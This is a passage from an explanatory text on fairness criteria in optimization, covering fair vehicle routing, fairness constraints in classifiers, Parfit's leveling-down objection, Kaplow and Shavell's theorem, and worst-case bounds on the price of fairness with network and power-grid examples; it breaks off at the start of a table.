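In a vehicle routing problem, several drivers start from a depot, visit a set of customers between them and return. Planners usually minimize the total distance, which can give some drivers much longer tours than others. Companies have practical reasons to even out the work, such as morale, service quality and spare capacity on the busiest vehicles. A common method is to minimize both the total distance and the range of tour lengths (the longest minus the shortest), and examine the plans with the best trade-offs.

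Matl and colleagues tested this on 60 problems, each with 14 customers and two to five vehicles, which were small enough for a computer to list every feasible plan. In the shortest plan, the longest tour was on average about twice as long as the shortest tour. For each of the six equality measures, they kept only the plans for which every shorter plan was less equal and every more equal plan was longer.

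With the two monotonic measures, about four plans per problem survived, and in all of them each driver took the shortest tour through their customers. With the other four measures, 30 to 43 plans survived, and only 15 to 18 percent of those consisted entirely of shortest tours. In the rest, at least one driver took a detour that served no customer and only made the tour lengths more alike. For 86 to 89 percent of the surviving plans, there was another plan with a lower total in which no driver travelled further, so these plans were Pareto-dominated from the drivers' point of view.

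One problem with five drivers shows the range of outcomes:

| Plan | Tour lengths | Total | Longest minus shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest total | 97.2, 78.0, 69.0, 53.1, 43.2 | 340.5 | 54.0 |
| A first step toward equality | 83.0, 78.0, 69.0, 68.6, 43.2 | 341.8 | 39.9 |
| Lexicographic optimum | 75.5, 74.7, 74.6, 72.8, 72.2 | 369.8 | 3.3 |
| Lowest Gini coefficient | 98.7, 98.7, 98.5, 98.3, 98.1 | 492.3 | 0.7 |

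The first step shortens the longest tour by 14 units and adds just over 1 unit to the total distance. The lexicographic plan is 9 percent longer than the shortest plan and spreads the work almost evenly. In the plan with the lowest Gini coefficient, every driver travels further than the driver with the longest tour in the shortest plan, so it would be hard to justify to the drivers as fair.

To fix this, Matl and colleagues required each driver to take the shortest tour through their customers. Around 70 percent of the remaining plans were still dominated, because a planner can also lengthen tours by giving drivers customers who live far apart. Some models impose a minimum tour length, which can have the same effect. In models with delivery times, a planner can also add needless waiting.

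Ljubić, Puerto and Torrejon (2026), in *Fair Vehicle Routing via Bilevel Optimization*, explain the failure using measures that sort the tours by length, multiply each length by a weight for its position, and add the results. A measure that counts only the longest tour gives it a weight of 1 and the others 0, whereas the range gives the longest tour a weight of 1 and the shortest a weight of −1. When a tour has a negative weight, lengthening it improves the score. They prove that every non-monotonic measure of this form has at least one negative weight.

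Their example has two drivers and six customers. The shortest plan has tours of 45.03 and 49.06. Minimizing the range, the variance or the Gini measure gives tours of 56.57 and 56.61, so the drivers travel 11.5 and 7.6 units further to close a gap of 4. If each driver must take the shortest tour through their customers, the tours are 50.48 and 53.52. The gap is then 3.04, only 1 unit less than in the shortest plan, and both drivers still travel about 5 units further. Ljubić and colleagues describe the remaining loss as a price of fairness, but neither driver benefits from it.

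Applying the rule also takes a lot of computation. The method uses two linked levels of optimization, one that divides the customers among the drivers and one that finds each driver's shortest tour. On problems with 25 locations, it almost never proved a plan optimal within an hour.

Sometimes the planner can avoid the conflict by measuring workloads over a longer period. In *Workload equity in multiperiod vehicle routing problems*, Nekooghadirli, Gendreau and colleagues (2026) found the shortest routes for each day and then assigned them to drivers without changing any route. They tested this on 300 problems with 50 to 100 customers a day. In the problems with 50 customers, the busiest driver's total over two days was on average 15 percent above an equal share. The excess fell to under 4 percent over three days and about 0.3 percent over five. So a company that wants fairness over a working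 week hardly needs to lengthen any tour. The method assumes that the planner knows the week's orders in advance, and Nekooghadirli and colleagues warn that it may work less well if drivers are supposed to keep the same customers. It also doesn't help if the same party faces a limit every week, as town B does.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a program that uses data on past cases to sort people into two categories, such as applicants who get a loan and applicants who don't. Training it is an optimization problem in which the designer minimizes a penalty for errors, called the loss. The designer can add a group parity criterion, for example that the approval rates of men and women differ by no more than a tolerance ε. A smaller ε makes the requirement stricter.

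A parity requirement does not specify whether to raise one group's rate or lower the other's. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another. It can reach parity by approving 20 more people in the second group or rejecting 20 more in the first. If each additional approval in the second group would lose the lender $500, and each of the 20 weakest approvals in the first earns it $200, the lender loses less by rejecting people. Both groups then have a 40 percent approval rate, and nobody in the second group has gained.

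Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, examined how each group's welfare, measured as the share of its members who receive the favorable decision, changes as ε shrinks. They worked with support vector machines, which separate two categories with a straight boundary. As a substitute for parity, they used a common fairness constraint that limits the covariance between people's group and their distance from the boundary.

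Because the constraint concerns distances from the boundary, the boundary can shift to meet a stricter ε without anyone crossing it. Every decision stays the same, the classifier counts as fairer, and the designer's loss rises. With further tightening, ε reaches a breakpoint, a value at which someone crosses the boundary. When this person loses a favorable decision, their group is worse off, the other group is no better off, and the designer's loss has risen again. A series of such changes can leave both groups with fewer favorable decisions than before.

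Hu and Chen tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of personal records, with men and women as the two groups. The constraint was binding when ε was below about 0.175. In that range, each group's welfare rose and fell irregularly as the requirement tightened, and some strict settings were Pareto-dominated by looser ones. A designer who always chooses the smaller ε will therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle, the rule that if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, the planner should rank it at least as high. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a favorable decision benefits the person who gets it, which isn't true of a loan the borrower can't repay.

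Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that fairness methods usually reach parity by leveling down. Russell and other researchers reported in 2022 that existing fairness methods for image classifiers tended to lower accuracy for all groups, and most for the group that started with the highest accuracy. For example, if a screening program detects more cancers in one group of patients than in another, a designer can equalize the detection rates by missing more cancers in the first group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell recommend instead requiring a minimum rate for every group, like the floor for town B. A designer can't meet a floor by making another group's results worse.

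### Choosing the fairest of the Pareto-optimal solutions

In *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020), Davide Viviano and Jelena Bradic propose a different order of steps for choosing rules that decide who receives a public program. The planner first finds the Pareto-optimal policies for the groups concerned and then picks the fairest of them. In the example where B can use only 50 hours, the Pareto-optimal solutions run from (180, 40) to (150, 50). Of these, (150, 50) has the smallest gap and is also the max-min solution. The equal solution of 50 each is excluded because it is not Pareto-optimal.

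This removes the waste but does not correct for a poor inequality measure. Both solutions in Bertsimas and colleagues' example are Pareto-optimal, so a planner who uses the Gini coefficient to choose between them would still pick the one that gives the worst-off party less.

The choice can also depend on options the planner does not choose. Suppose the options are (90, 45), (50, 50) and (50, 120). The third dominates the second, so the planner compares (90, 45) with (50, 120) and chooses (90, 45), which has the smaller gap. If (50, 120) becomes unavailable, nothing dominates (50, 50), and the planner switches to it. The rule therefore violates Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

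When finding all the Pareto-optimal solutions is too hard, a planner can start from any solution and maximize the total on the condition that nobody ends up with less. Starting from (50, 50), this leads to (150, 50). Nobody loses, but the gap of 100 returns, and some people would reject the change for that reason.

People who prefer the equal solution may have practical grounds. If the people of B resent the gap, or if A's extra health lets it outbid B for housing, then B is worse off at (150, 50) than the figures show, and the equal solution isn't really dominated. Influential families may also take more interest in the quality of hospitals or schools if they use the same ones as everyone else. All of these affect somebody's utility, so a careful model would include them. The philosophical dispute is whether equality has any value when, even after counting these effects, nobody is better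 off for it.

### The leveling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit put the objection in its best-known form in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* It is directed at people who think that inequality is bad in itself and not just because of its effects. Set out as premises, it consists of four claims that cannot all be true:

1. Inequality is bad in itself.
2. If so, any change that removes an inequality makes the outcome better in at least one respect.
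3. Leveling down removes an inequality and benefits nobody.
4. A change that benefits nobody does not make the outcome better in any respect.

Parfit argues that if inequality is bad in itself, it would be in one way better if everyone who can see went blind, even though this would do nothing for people who are already blind. Many readers find this incredible and reject the premise.

In response to Parfit, the egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin keeps the belief that inequality is bad in itself and denies that a change must benefit someone in order to be better in some respect. He thinks that an afterlife in which the wicked are happier than the saints would be in one respect better, because more just, if the wicked fared as they deserved, even if the saints gained nothing. Parfit's work on future generations gives another example. A policy that uses up natural resources may also change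 who is born. The people who live later may have a low quality of life, but the policy has not made them worse off, since they would not have existed without it. Most people still think the outcome is worse than if the resources had been conserved.

Temkin does not want to blind anyone. On this view equality is one value among several, and the loss of sight far outweighs the gain in equality. A planner can express the same position as a score. Let the authority maximize total utility minus *w* times the gap between the towns, with B again limited to 50 hours. One more unit for A adds 1 to the total and 1 to the gap, so it changes the score by 1 − *w*. The result depends on *w* as follows:

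- Below 0.5, the solution stays at (180, 40).
- Between 0.5 and 1, the solution is (150, 50), and A keeps everything that B can't use.
- Above 1, a gain for A lowers the score, and the solution is (50, 50).

An egalitarian with a *w* of 0.8 accepts that (50, 50) is better than (150, 50) in one respect but would never choose it. In the two-town case, the objection therefore affects the decision only if *w* is above 1. In some combined measures, *w* never exceeds 1. The economist Amartya Sen proposed multiplying average income by one minus the Gini coefficient, which for two parties amounts to a *w* of 0.5.

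Other egalitarians question whether removing an inequality always makes an outcome better in some respect. The philosopher Andrew Mason suggests that equality has value only if it benefits somebody. This rules out leveling down, but it makes the value of an outcome depend on what the authority compares it with, and the comparisons can run in a circle. For instance, suppose exact equality adds 120 units to an outcome's total whenever it leaves somebody better off than the alternative would. Then (50, 50) beats (165, 45), because B gains 5 and 100 + 120 is more than 210. (165, 45) beats (150, 50), by 210 to 200. But (150, 50) beats (50, 50), because equality now benefits nobody and earns no bonus. Whichever of the three solutions the authority chooses, it will consider another one better.

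One can also argue that leveling down does benefit someone. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, treats unfairness as bad for the person who suffers it. On that account, B gains when A comes down to 50 because B no longer suffers an unfair difference, and B's utility should include this gain. But it is hard to explain what has improved in the lives of people in B if they never hear about A.

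Parfit pointed out that many egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing, as when an authority neglects one town because it dislikes the people there. They don't think inequality is bad in itself, so the levelling-down objection doesn't apply to their view. But their view also gives no reason to equalize the towns when B's limit is nobody's fault.

Parfit's alternative, the priority view or prioritarianism, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how others are doing. Parfit compares this with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would have the same trouble if nobody else existed. α-fairness, with any α above zero, has this form. Each party contributes a term that depends only on its own utility and increases with that utility at a decreasing rate. Raising A's utility while the others' stay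 the same therefore always raises the score, so the solution is never dominated.

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raised an objection to the priority view in 2009. Consider one person who can have either a certain utility of 100 or an even chance of 40 or 180, which averages 110. Nobody else is affected, so fairness between people is not at issue, and it seems that a planner should choose whatever is best for this person in expectation. With an α of 0.5, each outcome counts by its square root (leaving out a constant factor). The certain option scores 10 and the gamble scores about 9.87, so the planner has to refuse the gamble even though its expected utility is higher. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that comparisons between people do matter. A prioritarian can apply the extra weight to expected utility instead, which gives up some of the concern for how people's lives actually turn out.

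### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

A fairness standard need not depend on utilities. The authority might hold that the towns should receive equal hours, that patients should wait in the same queue, or that people should get what they deserve. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell call a standard welfarist if it depends only on how well off each person is, and non-welfarist otherwise. They proved in 2001 that every non-welfarist standard sometimes conflicts with the Pareto principle.

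The proof starts from the fact that a non-welfarist standard must rank some pair of options differently even though each person is as well off under one as under the other. Suppose the authority has two plans for its service, and both yield 150 for A and 50 for B. In the first, each town gets 50 hours. In the second, A gets 45 hours and B gets 55, but a better schedule of visits makes up for A's lost hours, and B's extra hours go to travel. The authority ranks the first plan higher because it thinks equal hours are fairer.

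Suppose a slight improvement to the second plan gives each town another tenth of a unit. If very small changes to a plan change its score only slightly, some improvements are too small to reverse the ranking. The authority then still ranks the equal-hours plan higher, although both towns would be better off under the second plan.

Kaplow and Shavell conclude that fairness should have no independent weight in judging policies. If people dislike unfair treatment, that dislike is already part of their utility. Their theorem does not cover rules based on gaps between utilities, which are welfarist in this sense because they depend only on utilities. Those rules can violate the Pareto principle more directly, as in the example of the idle nurses.

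The proof assumes that there is some good, such as money, of which everyone would like a little more, and that the standard is continuous, so its scores don't jump. The legal scholar Howard Chang rejects continuity. Someone can use fairness to choose between options that are equally good for each person, but set it aside whenever everyone would gain from the less fair option. This ranking is not continuous, but it never goes against a unanimous preference. Similarly, the theorem doesn't apply to choosing the fairest of the Pareto-optimal solutions, because the planner never gives each option a fixed score.

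Continuity has some appeal, though. It seems odd that equal hours could decide the choice when the towns are exactly as well off either way, yet have no weight against one extra second of good health for each person. Kaplow and Shavell can reply that a value so easily outweighed was never very important.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang argued in 2003 that the theorem leaves room for fairness. It takes people's preferences as given and shows that a continuous standard that respects the Pareto principle must be some function of their utilities. It doesn't specify which function, so a planner can choose one on grounds of fairness, using facts about resources.

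The two egalitarian-equivalent divisions of the bakers' bread illustrate this. A planner can reach either one by scoring each baker's share as the number of loaves that the baker would like equally well if they came with a full day's rest, or with none, and then making the lower score as high as possible. A share that a baker prefers always gets a higher score, so this never makes both bakers worse off. Both methods are welfarist by Kaplow and Shavell's definition, but their results differ by 15 loaves because they compare people with different talents and tastes for leisure in different ways, and the bakers' preferences do not determine which comparison to use.

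## How much total utility fairness can cost

Even a fair solution that wastes nothing usually has a lower total than the total-maximizing one. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), gave this loss its usual measure:

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total of the fair solution) / largest possible total

For the two towns, the largest possible total utility is 220. Max-min fairness reduces it by 70, or 32 percent, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by 20 percent, and proportional fairness by 9 percent.

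These percentages depend on what counts as zero utility. Suppose each town has 200 units of good health that the nurses don't affect. If the authority includes them, total utility is 620 under the utility-maximizing allocation and 550 under the max-min allocation. The price of fairness falls from 32 percent to 11 percent, although everyone in A and B is as well off as before. A reported price of fairness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what its utilities measure.

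### The worst case for equal best outcomes

The 2011 theorem covers problems with *n* parties in which the utility set is convex and every party has the same best possible utility. (The bounds can fail for indivisible goods, where a planner can't mix two outcomes.) In these problems the price of fairness is at most

- 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* for proportional fairness,
- 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² for max-min fairness.

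*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) later derived the exact worst case for proportional fairness, which is sometimes slightly lower than the first formula gives. The second formula was already exact.

| Parties | Max-min fairness | Proportional fairness, 2011 formula | Proportional fairness, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
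| 9 | 64.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

A data network with five flows on a chain of three links, each with a capacity of 1, reaches the max-min bound. Three short flows each use a different link, and two long flows use all three. The total-maximizing solution gives each short flow 1 and the long flows nothing, for a total of 3. Max-min fairness gives every flow 1/3, so the total is 5/3 and the price of fairness is 44 percent. The short flows lose 2 units in total and the long flows gain 2/3, because each unit sent on a long flow uses capacity on all three links.

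Proportional fairness gives each short flow 0.6 and each long flow 0.2, for a total of 2.2, which is 27 percent below the maximum. Its worst case for five flows is a chain of two links with two short flows and three long ones. Each short flow then gets 0.4 and each long flow 0.2, for a total of 1.4, which is 30 percent below the maximum of 2.

The proof shows that no problem can be worse than networks of this kind. It replaces the original problem with a simpler one whose loss is at least as large. Because the utility set is convex, one can draw a flat boundary (for two parties, a straight line) that touches the set at the fair solution and has the whole set on one side. The boundary has an equation of the form

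*c*₁*u*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*u*ₙ = 1,

which one can read as a budget. The parties share one unit of some resource, and party *i* needs *c*ᵢ of it for each unit of utility. The budget allows everything that was feasible before and perhaps more, so the largest total can only rise. With a suitable choice of boundary, the fair solution stays where it was. The price of fairness under the budget is therefore at least as high as in the original problem, and it is enough to find the worst budget.

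If each party's best utility is 1, reaching it can't take more than the whole resource, so no *c*ᵢ is above 1. Within that limit, the loss is largest when the parties differ as much as possible in what they need:

- Some number *y* of them are cheap. Each needs 1/*y* of the resource to reach 1, so all of them can reach it together.
- The other *n* − *y* are expensive, and each needs the whole resource to reach 1.

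The total-maximizing solution serves only the *y* parties that need less of the resource per unit of utility, for a total utility of *y*. Max-min fairness gives all *n* parties the same utility *m*. The *y* parties together use *m* of the resource, and each of the other *n* − *y* parties uses *m*. The resource totals 1, so *m* is 1/(*n* − *y* + 1). The fair solution's total utility is therefore *n*/(*n* − *y* + 1), which as a share of the maximum *y* is *n*/(*y*(*n* − *y* + 1)). This share is smallest when *y* is (*n* + 1)/2, which gives the max-min bound.

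Proportional fairness instead gives each party an equal share of the resource, 1/*n*. An efficient party gets utility *y*/*n* from its share, and an inefficient one gets 1/*n*. The ratio of the fair total to the maximum total, *y*, is (*y* + *n*/*y* − 1)/*n*, which is smallest when *y* = √*n*.

For five parties √*n* is about 2.24, but the number of parties that need less of the resource must be whole. A fraction causes no problem for max-min fairness, since a third party can be partly served. It does for proportional fairness, and Cao and colleagues traced the error in the 2011 formula to this. The older calculation in effect treats the partly served party as needing less of the resource in one part of the fair total and more in the other. Once the party has a single level of need, the worst case is a little milder. The correction is zero when *n* is a square number and largest, in relative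 terms, for two parties. In the worst two-party case, the first party needs 73 percent of the resource to reach its best and the second needs all of it. The total-maximizing solution gives them utilities of 1 and 0.27, and proportional fairness gives them 0.68 and 0.5.

In 2012 Bertsimas and colleagues extended the analysis to every α above zero. In a network of this type with *y* links, α-fairness gives each short flow *y*^(1/α) times as much as each long flow. With four links, for example, a short flow gets four times as much at α = 1, twice as much at α = 2 and almost the same at very large α. Working out the totals as before and taking the worst *y* gives the bound

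1 − min over *y* from 1 to *n* of (*y*^(1+1/α) + *n* − *y*) / (*y*^(1+1/α) + (*n* − *y*)*y*).

The bound rises with α and with the number of parties. For large *n*, the guaranteed share of total utility shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−α/(α+1)), which is 1/√*n* for proportional fairness and close to 1/*n* for very large α. The formula allows fractional values of *y*, so it can slightly overstate the worst case. For a range of values of α and *n*, Bertsimas and colleagues built problems whose price of fairness was within half a percentage point of the bound on average, and never more than 2.3 points below it.

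### Unequal best outcomes

The towns' best outcomes are 180 and 100, so the table does not apply to them directly, and their prices of 9 and 20 percent are both above its two-party limits. The theorem does apply if the authority measures each town's utility as a share of its best. The total-maximizing solution then gives 1 and 0.4, a total of 1.4. Proportional fairness gives 0.83 and 0.5, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 0.625 to each. The prices are 4.8 and 10.7 percent, below the limits of 6.7 and 11.1. But the total now adds shares of each town's best outcome instead of days of good health. The nurses go to the same places as before, and the prices are about half as large only because utility is measured differently.

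For utilities that do have a common unit, Cao and colleagues found the exact maximum share of total utility that fairness can lose, given each party's best possible outcome. They apply max-min fairness to normalized utilities, as in the 2011 theorem, so with two parties it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If the two parties' best outcomes are 180 and 100, the maximum loss is 22.2 percent under proportional fairness and 22.4 percent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

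In the towns' case, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution loses 20 percent of total utility, which is close to its limit. Proportional fairness loses much less than its limit because A's clinic can use only 60 hours. If an hour in A yielded 1.8 units and A could use all 100 hours, the total-maximizing solution would send every nurse there, for a total of 180. Proportional fairness would split the hours equally and produce 90 units in A and 50 in the other town. The loss would be 40 out of 180, which equals the 22.2 percent limit.

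The limits on the loss rise as the parties' best possible outcomes become more unequal. They approach 1 − 1/*n* when one of the *n* parties could gain a great deal and the others very little, so nearly half the total utility can be lost with two parties and nearly 89 percent with nine.

With *n* parties, the loss under either rule can't exceed 1 − 1/*n* of the maximum total. Proportional fairness gives each party 1/*n* of the resource in the budget described above, and nobody's best outcome needs more than the whole resource, so everyone gets at least 1/*n* of their best. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives two parties the same guarantee, and so does its extension to larger groups, max-min fairness, which raises the lowest share first, then the second lowest. The fair total is therefore at least 1/*n* of the sum of all the best outcomes, and no solution has a total above that sum. The 2011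 formulas for unequal best outcomes sometimes exceed this limit. For nine parties, where the limit is 88.9 percent, they go up to 89.7 percent under proportional fairness and 96 percent under max-min fairness.

Max-min fairness in raw units has no such guarantee. In the remote village C, 100 nursing hours produce a single unit. Proportional fairness gives each of the three places a third of the hours, which yields 100, 33.3 and 0.3 units and lowers the total by 39 percent. Max-min fairness gives each place just under 1 unit and lowers the total by almost 99 percent. If C's nurses accomplished even less, the loss could come arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

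### What the worst-off lose when the total comes first

The price of fairness records what the total loses when a planner cares about the worst-off. In their 2012 paper Bertsimas and colleagues also measured the opposite loss, which they call the price of efficiency:

price of efficiency = (highest possible minimum − lowest utility in the chosen solution) / highest possible minimum

The highest possible minimum for the towns is 75. The total-maximizing solution leaves B with 40, so its price of efficiency is 47 percent. Proportional fairness leaves B with 50, which lowers the price of efficiency to 33 percent, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution leaves B with 62.5, which lowers it to 17 percent.

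This price also has an exact upper limit when all parties have equal best outcomes. In the worst case, *n* − 1 parties reach their best outcome and the last one, whose utility takes a lot of resources to raise, gets very little. Under proportional fairness, the last party can end up with 1/*n* of its best outcome, and the limit is 1 − (2*n* − 1)/*n*², or 25 percent for two parties and 56 percent for four. For large *n*, the share of the highest possible minimum that the worst-off party is sure to get shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/α), so a larger α guarantees that party a larger share. With four parties, the two limits are as follows.

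| α | Limit on the price of fairness | Limit on the price of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total-maximizing) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 25% | 56% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| 3 | 32% | 21% |
| infinity (max-min fairness) | 36% | 0% |

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that managers use such limits to choose α, which is otherwise hard to interpret. With four parties, a manager who will accept a loss of at most 20 percent of the total can choose an α of up to about 0.6. One who wants equal limits on the total's loss and the worst-off party's loss would choose about 2. They see little reason to choose a finite value above 2 with four parties, because going from 2 to infinity, which is max-min fairness, raises the limit on the total's loss by only 6 percentage points and removes the worst-off party's loss. Similarly, values below 0.5 protect the worst-off party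 so little that a manager might as well maximize the total.

Choosing α this way saves the parties from having to agree on which past cases are typical. Airlines, for example, would each want the regulator to calibrate the rule on the days that suit them.

But the two columns describe different problems. In the worst case for the price of efficiency, the α-fair and total-maximizing solutions both give the parties that need less of the resource per unit of utility everything they can use and leave the rest to the party that needs more, so the price of fairness is zero. No manager faces a 30 percent loss in one column and a 32 percent loss in the other at the same time, and a value of α that balances the limits may leave the actual losses far from balanced.

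Using the word "price" also assumes that the total is the right thing to count. Bertsimas and colleagues justify this on the grounds that managers already use the total, and that no other measure of efficiency would be acceptable if the parties could compensate each other in cash. Someone who thinks that benefits matter more to the worse-off can instead measure the loss from maximizing the total. Atkinson's work on inequality provides a way to do this, by finding the equal level of utility for everyone that would be as good as the actual distribution. For a planner with an α of 2, the total-maximizing 180 and 40 are as good as 65 for each town, and the α-fair solution of 110 and 63 is as good as 80 for each. By that planner's standard, maximizing the total loses about 19 percent.

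### When fairness costs nothing

If an hour of nursing yielded 1 unit in either town, every division of the 100 hours between them would produce 100 units, so the authority could choose any division it considered fair without reducing the total.

This holds more generally when the set of achievable utilities is a polymatroid. In a polymatroid, the only limits are ceilings on the joint utility of each group of parties, and adding a party to a group raises its ceiling by no more than adding the same party to a smaller group within it. For example, suppose three villages draw water from one reservoir through a main pipe that can carry 100 units, and the first two share a branch that can carry 50. Max-min fairness gives them 25, 25 and 50 units, which still add up to the full 100.

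The proof starts from a Pareto-optimal solution, in which no party can gain while the others stay where they are. Each party must therefore belong to some group that has reached its ceiling. The condition on the ceilings implies that if two groups have reached theirs, so has the group that combines them. Combining all such groups gives the full set of parties, which must then also have reached its ceiling. Every Pareto-optimal solution therefore has the same total utility, and the price of fairness is zero under any criterion. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this result to Chakrabarty and other researchers (2009), and call the condition somewhat restrictive.

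The chain of links fails the condition. A long flow alone can carry 1 unit, and adding a short flow leaves the maximum total at 1 because the two share a link. Adding a second short flow on another link then raises the maximum total from 1 to 2, although adding that flow to the long flow alone would have left it at 1. This is why giving the long flow one unit can displace more than one unit elsewhere.

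Fairness can also leave total utility unchanged for less general reasons. The total-maximizing solution may already meet the criterion, as it does for the towns at any α below 0.73, or the parties may be able to transfer benefits one for one. If A could give the other town 70 of its 180 units, both would have 110, and the total would still be 220. The towns can't do this because their benefit is health, but firms can do it with money.

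### When a fairer rule has a higher total

With two parties, raising α never increases total utility, because it moves the solution steadily along the frontier, away from the largest total. With more parties, a larger α can increase the total, although the table for four parties might suggest otherwise. Ao Tang, Jiantao Wang and Steven Low showed in 2006 that a larger α can increase a network's throughput, the total amount of data it carries, and that max-min fairness can have a higher throughput than proportional fairness.

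For example, a network might carry five flows over two narrow links with a capacity of 10 each and two wide links with a capacity of 30 each. One long flow uses both narrow links. Two middle flows each use one narrow link and one wide link. Each wide link carries one middle flow and one of the other two flows.

| Criterion | Long flow | Each middle flow | Each wide-link flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
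| Total-maximizing | 10 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Proportional fairness | 4 | 6 | 24 | 64 |
| Max-min fairness | 5 | 5 | 25 | 65 |

Giving the long flow one more unit takes a unit from each middle flow, which frees a unit on each wide link for the flow there. The total rises by 1. At the proportionally fair solution, this change would raise the long flow by 25 percent and the two wide-link flows by about 4 percent each, and lower the two middle flows by about 17 percent each. These percentage changes cancel, so proportional fairness goes no further. Max-min fairness gives priority to the long flow, which has the least, and raises it until it equals the middle flows. In this network, the worst-off and best-off flows both gain from the change, at the expense of the middle flows.

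As α rises from zero, the total falls from 70 to about 64 near α = 1 and then climbs back toward 65. No fair solution can exceed 70, so the price of fairness is never negative. But a planner who accepts a total below 70 can't assume that a smaller α will lose less utility.

### Losses on the power grid

In electricity distribution, houses at the near and far ends of a cable resemble short and long flows. Houses with solar panels feed power into a grid built to carry it the other way. This raises the voltage, most of all toward the far end of the line, because power from there travels through more cable. When the voltage gets too high, the network operator has to curtail some panels, so that they feed in less power than they could.

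Suppose two houses share a power line, with the second twice as far from the substation as the first, and each can feed in up to 5 kilowatts of solar power. In a simple linear model, a kilowatt from the far house raises the voltage at the end of the line twice as much as one from the near house. The voltage limit requires the near house's output plus twice the far house's output to be at most 10 kilowatts. The highest possible total is 7.5 kilowatts, with the near house feeding in 5 and the far house 2.5. Under max-min fairness, each house feeds in 3.33 kilowatts, for a total of 6.67. This is 11.1 percent below the highest total, the largest loss max-min fairness can cause for two parties with equal best outcomes.

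Proportional fairness loses no total utility here, since the allocation with the largest total, 5 and 2.5, also has the largest product. But it leaves the far house with 25 percent less than max-min fairness would, which is the worst possible price of efficiency for two parties. Both extremes occur in an ordinary situation where one house is twice as far away as the other.

The loss grows with the length of the line. The table applies the same rule to five evenly spaced houses. The voltage limit is just high enough for the last house to feed in its 5 kilowatts if all the others are switched off.

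| Criterion | Output in kilowatts, nearest house first | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-maximizing | 5, 5, 3.3, 0, 0 | 13.3 | – |
| Proportional fairness | 5, 2.5, 1.7, 1.25, 1 | 11.4 | 14% |
| Max-min fairness | 1.7 each | 8.3 | 38% |

With 20 houses, the price of max-min fairness reaches 67 percent. It is usually lower on real lines, because voltage is a problem only when the sun is strong and local demand is low, and a smaller share of the whole year's output is curtailed.

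de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, reviewed the research on how operators could share out such limits. The most common approach is to treat every household equally, with the same curtailment or the same permitted capacity wherever it is on the line. Another is to curtail everyone by the same percentage of what their panels could produce. The review calls this second approach proportional, but it differs from proportional fairness, which in the example curtails the last house by 80 percent and the first not at all.

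According to de Carvalho and colleagues, the operator usually bears the price of fairness, through higher operating costs or less renewable power on its network. Households near the substation also bear part of it when the operator reduces their output so that those at the end of the line can feed in as much. Regulators have to decide how high a price is acceptable. One voltage-control scheme in the review builds in such a limit by switching between a fair mode and a cost-minimizing mode, depending on a preset level of economic benefit for the operator.

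Yet few of the proposed schemes come with an estimate of their price of fairness, and de Carvalho and colleagues list this among the main gaps in the research. In the examples above, the same rule of equal output has a price of fairness of 11 percent on a line with two houses and 67 percent on one with 20, so a regulator can't infer it from the rule alone.

### Worst cases and measured losses

Researchers have often measured a price of fairness well below the worst case. When Bertsimas and colleagues simulated bad-weather delays for four airlines, the loss from max-min fairness was at most 9 percent of the achievable savings in flight delays, compared with a worst-case limit of 36 percent. The loss was around 30 percent when they counted passengers' delays. Cao and colleagues cite a study of kidney exchanges in which the price was small, and one of heart transplants in which proportional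 fairness had a lower price than max-min fairness.

The structure of the worst case explains much of the difference. It requires some parties to use very little of the resource per unit of benefit and others to use a great deal. Four large airlines can save similar amounts of delay with a landing slot, whereas houses at opposite ends of a long cable differ greatly. The bounds are most informative when only a few parties share a resource. For 100 parties, the max-min limit on the loss is 96 percent, which rules out almost nothing. A planner who relies on the bounds alone may also be too cautious. Under the bounds, an airline planner with a 20 percent tolerance would have had to choose a mild α, although full max-min fairness would have met the tolerance with the loss measured in flights.

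One weakness of measured prices of fairness is that they usually assume a fixed set of participants. Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, consider systems that depend on voluntary cooperation, such as households that run appliances at off-peak times or cyclists who return shared bikes to a less convenient station. Each participant offers several possible plans, and the system looks for a combination that works well overall. People who keep getting inconvenient plans may drop out. Nikolíc and colleagues therefore give separate weights to system efficiency, average discomfort, and how unevenly the discomfort falls. The weight on average discomfort guards against leveling down.

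Suppose 40 flexible households shift their laundry to the night and each takes 1 kilowatt off the evening peak. A rota that spreads the inconvenience over the whole neighborhood takes off only 36 kilowatts, because some people can't shift as much. If everyone keeps participating, the rota has a price of fairness of 10 percent. But if five of the 40 households tire of doing all the work and leave, the original plan takes off only 35 kilowatts, one less than the rota.

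## Which parties give up utility

The price of fairness is one number for a whole group, so it doesn't show whether many parties give up a little or one party gives up nearly everything. To find out, a planner has to compare each party's utility under the fair solution with its utility under the solution that maximizes total utility.

### Baselines and exchange rates

The planner measures each party's gain or loss against a baseline, which in most of the literature is the solution that maximizes total utility. The exchange rate is the sum of the losses divided by the sum of the gains.

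| Fair solution for the two towns | A gives up | B receives | Exchange rate | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
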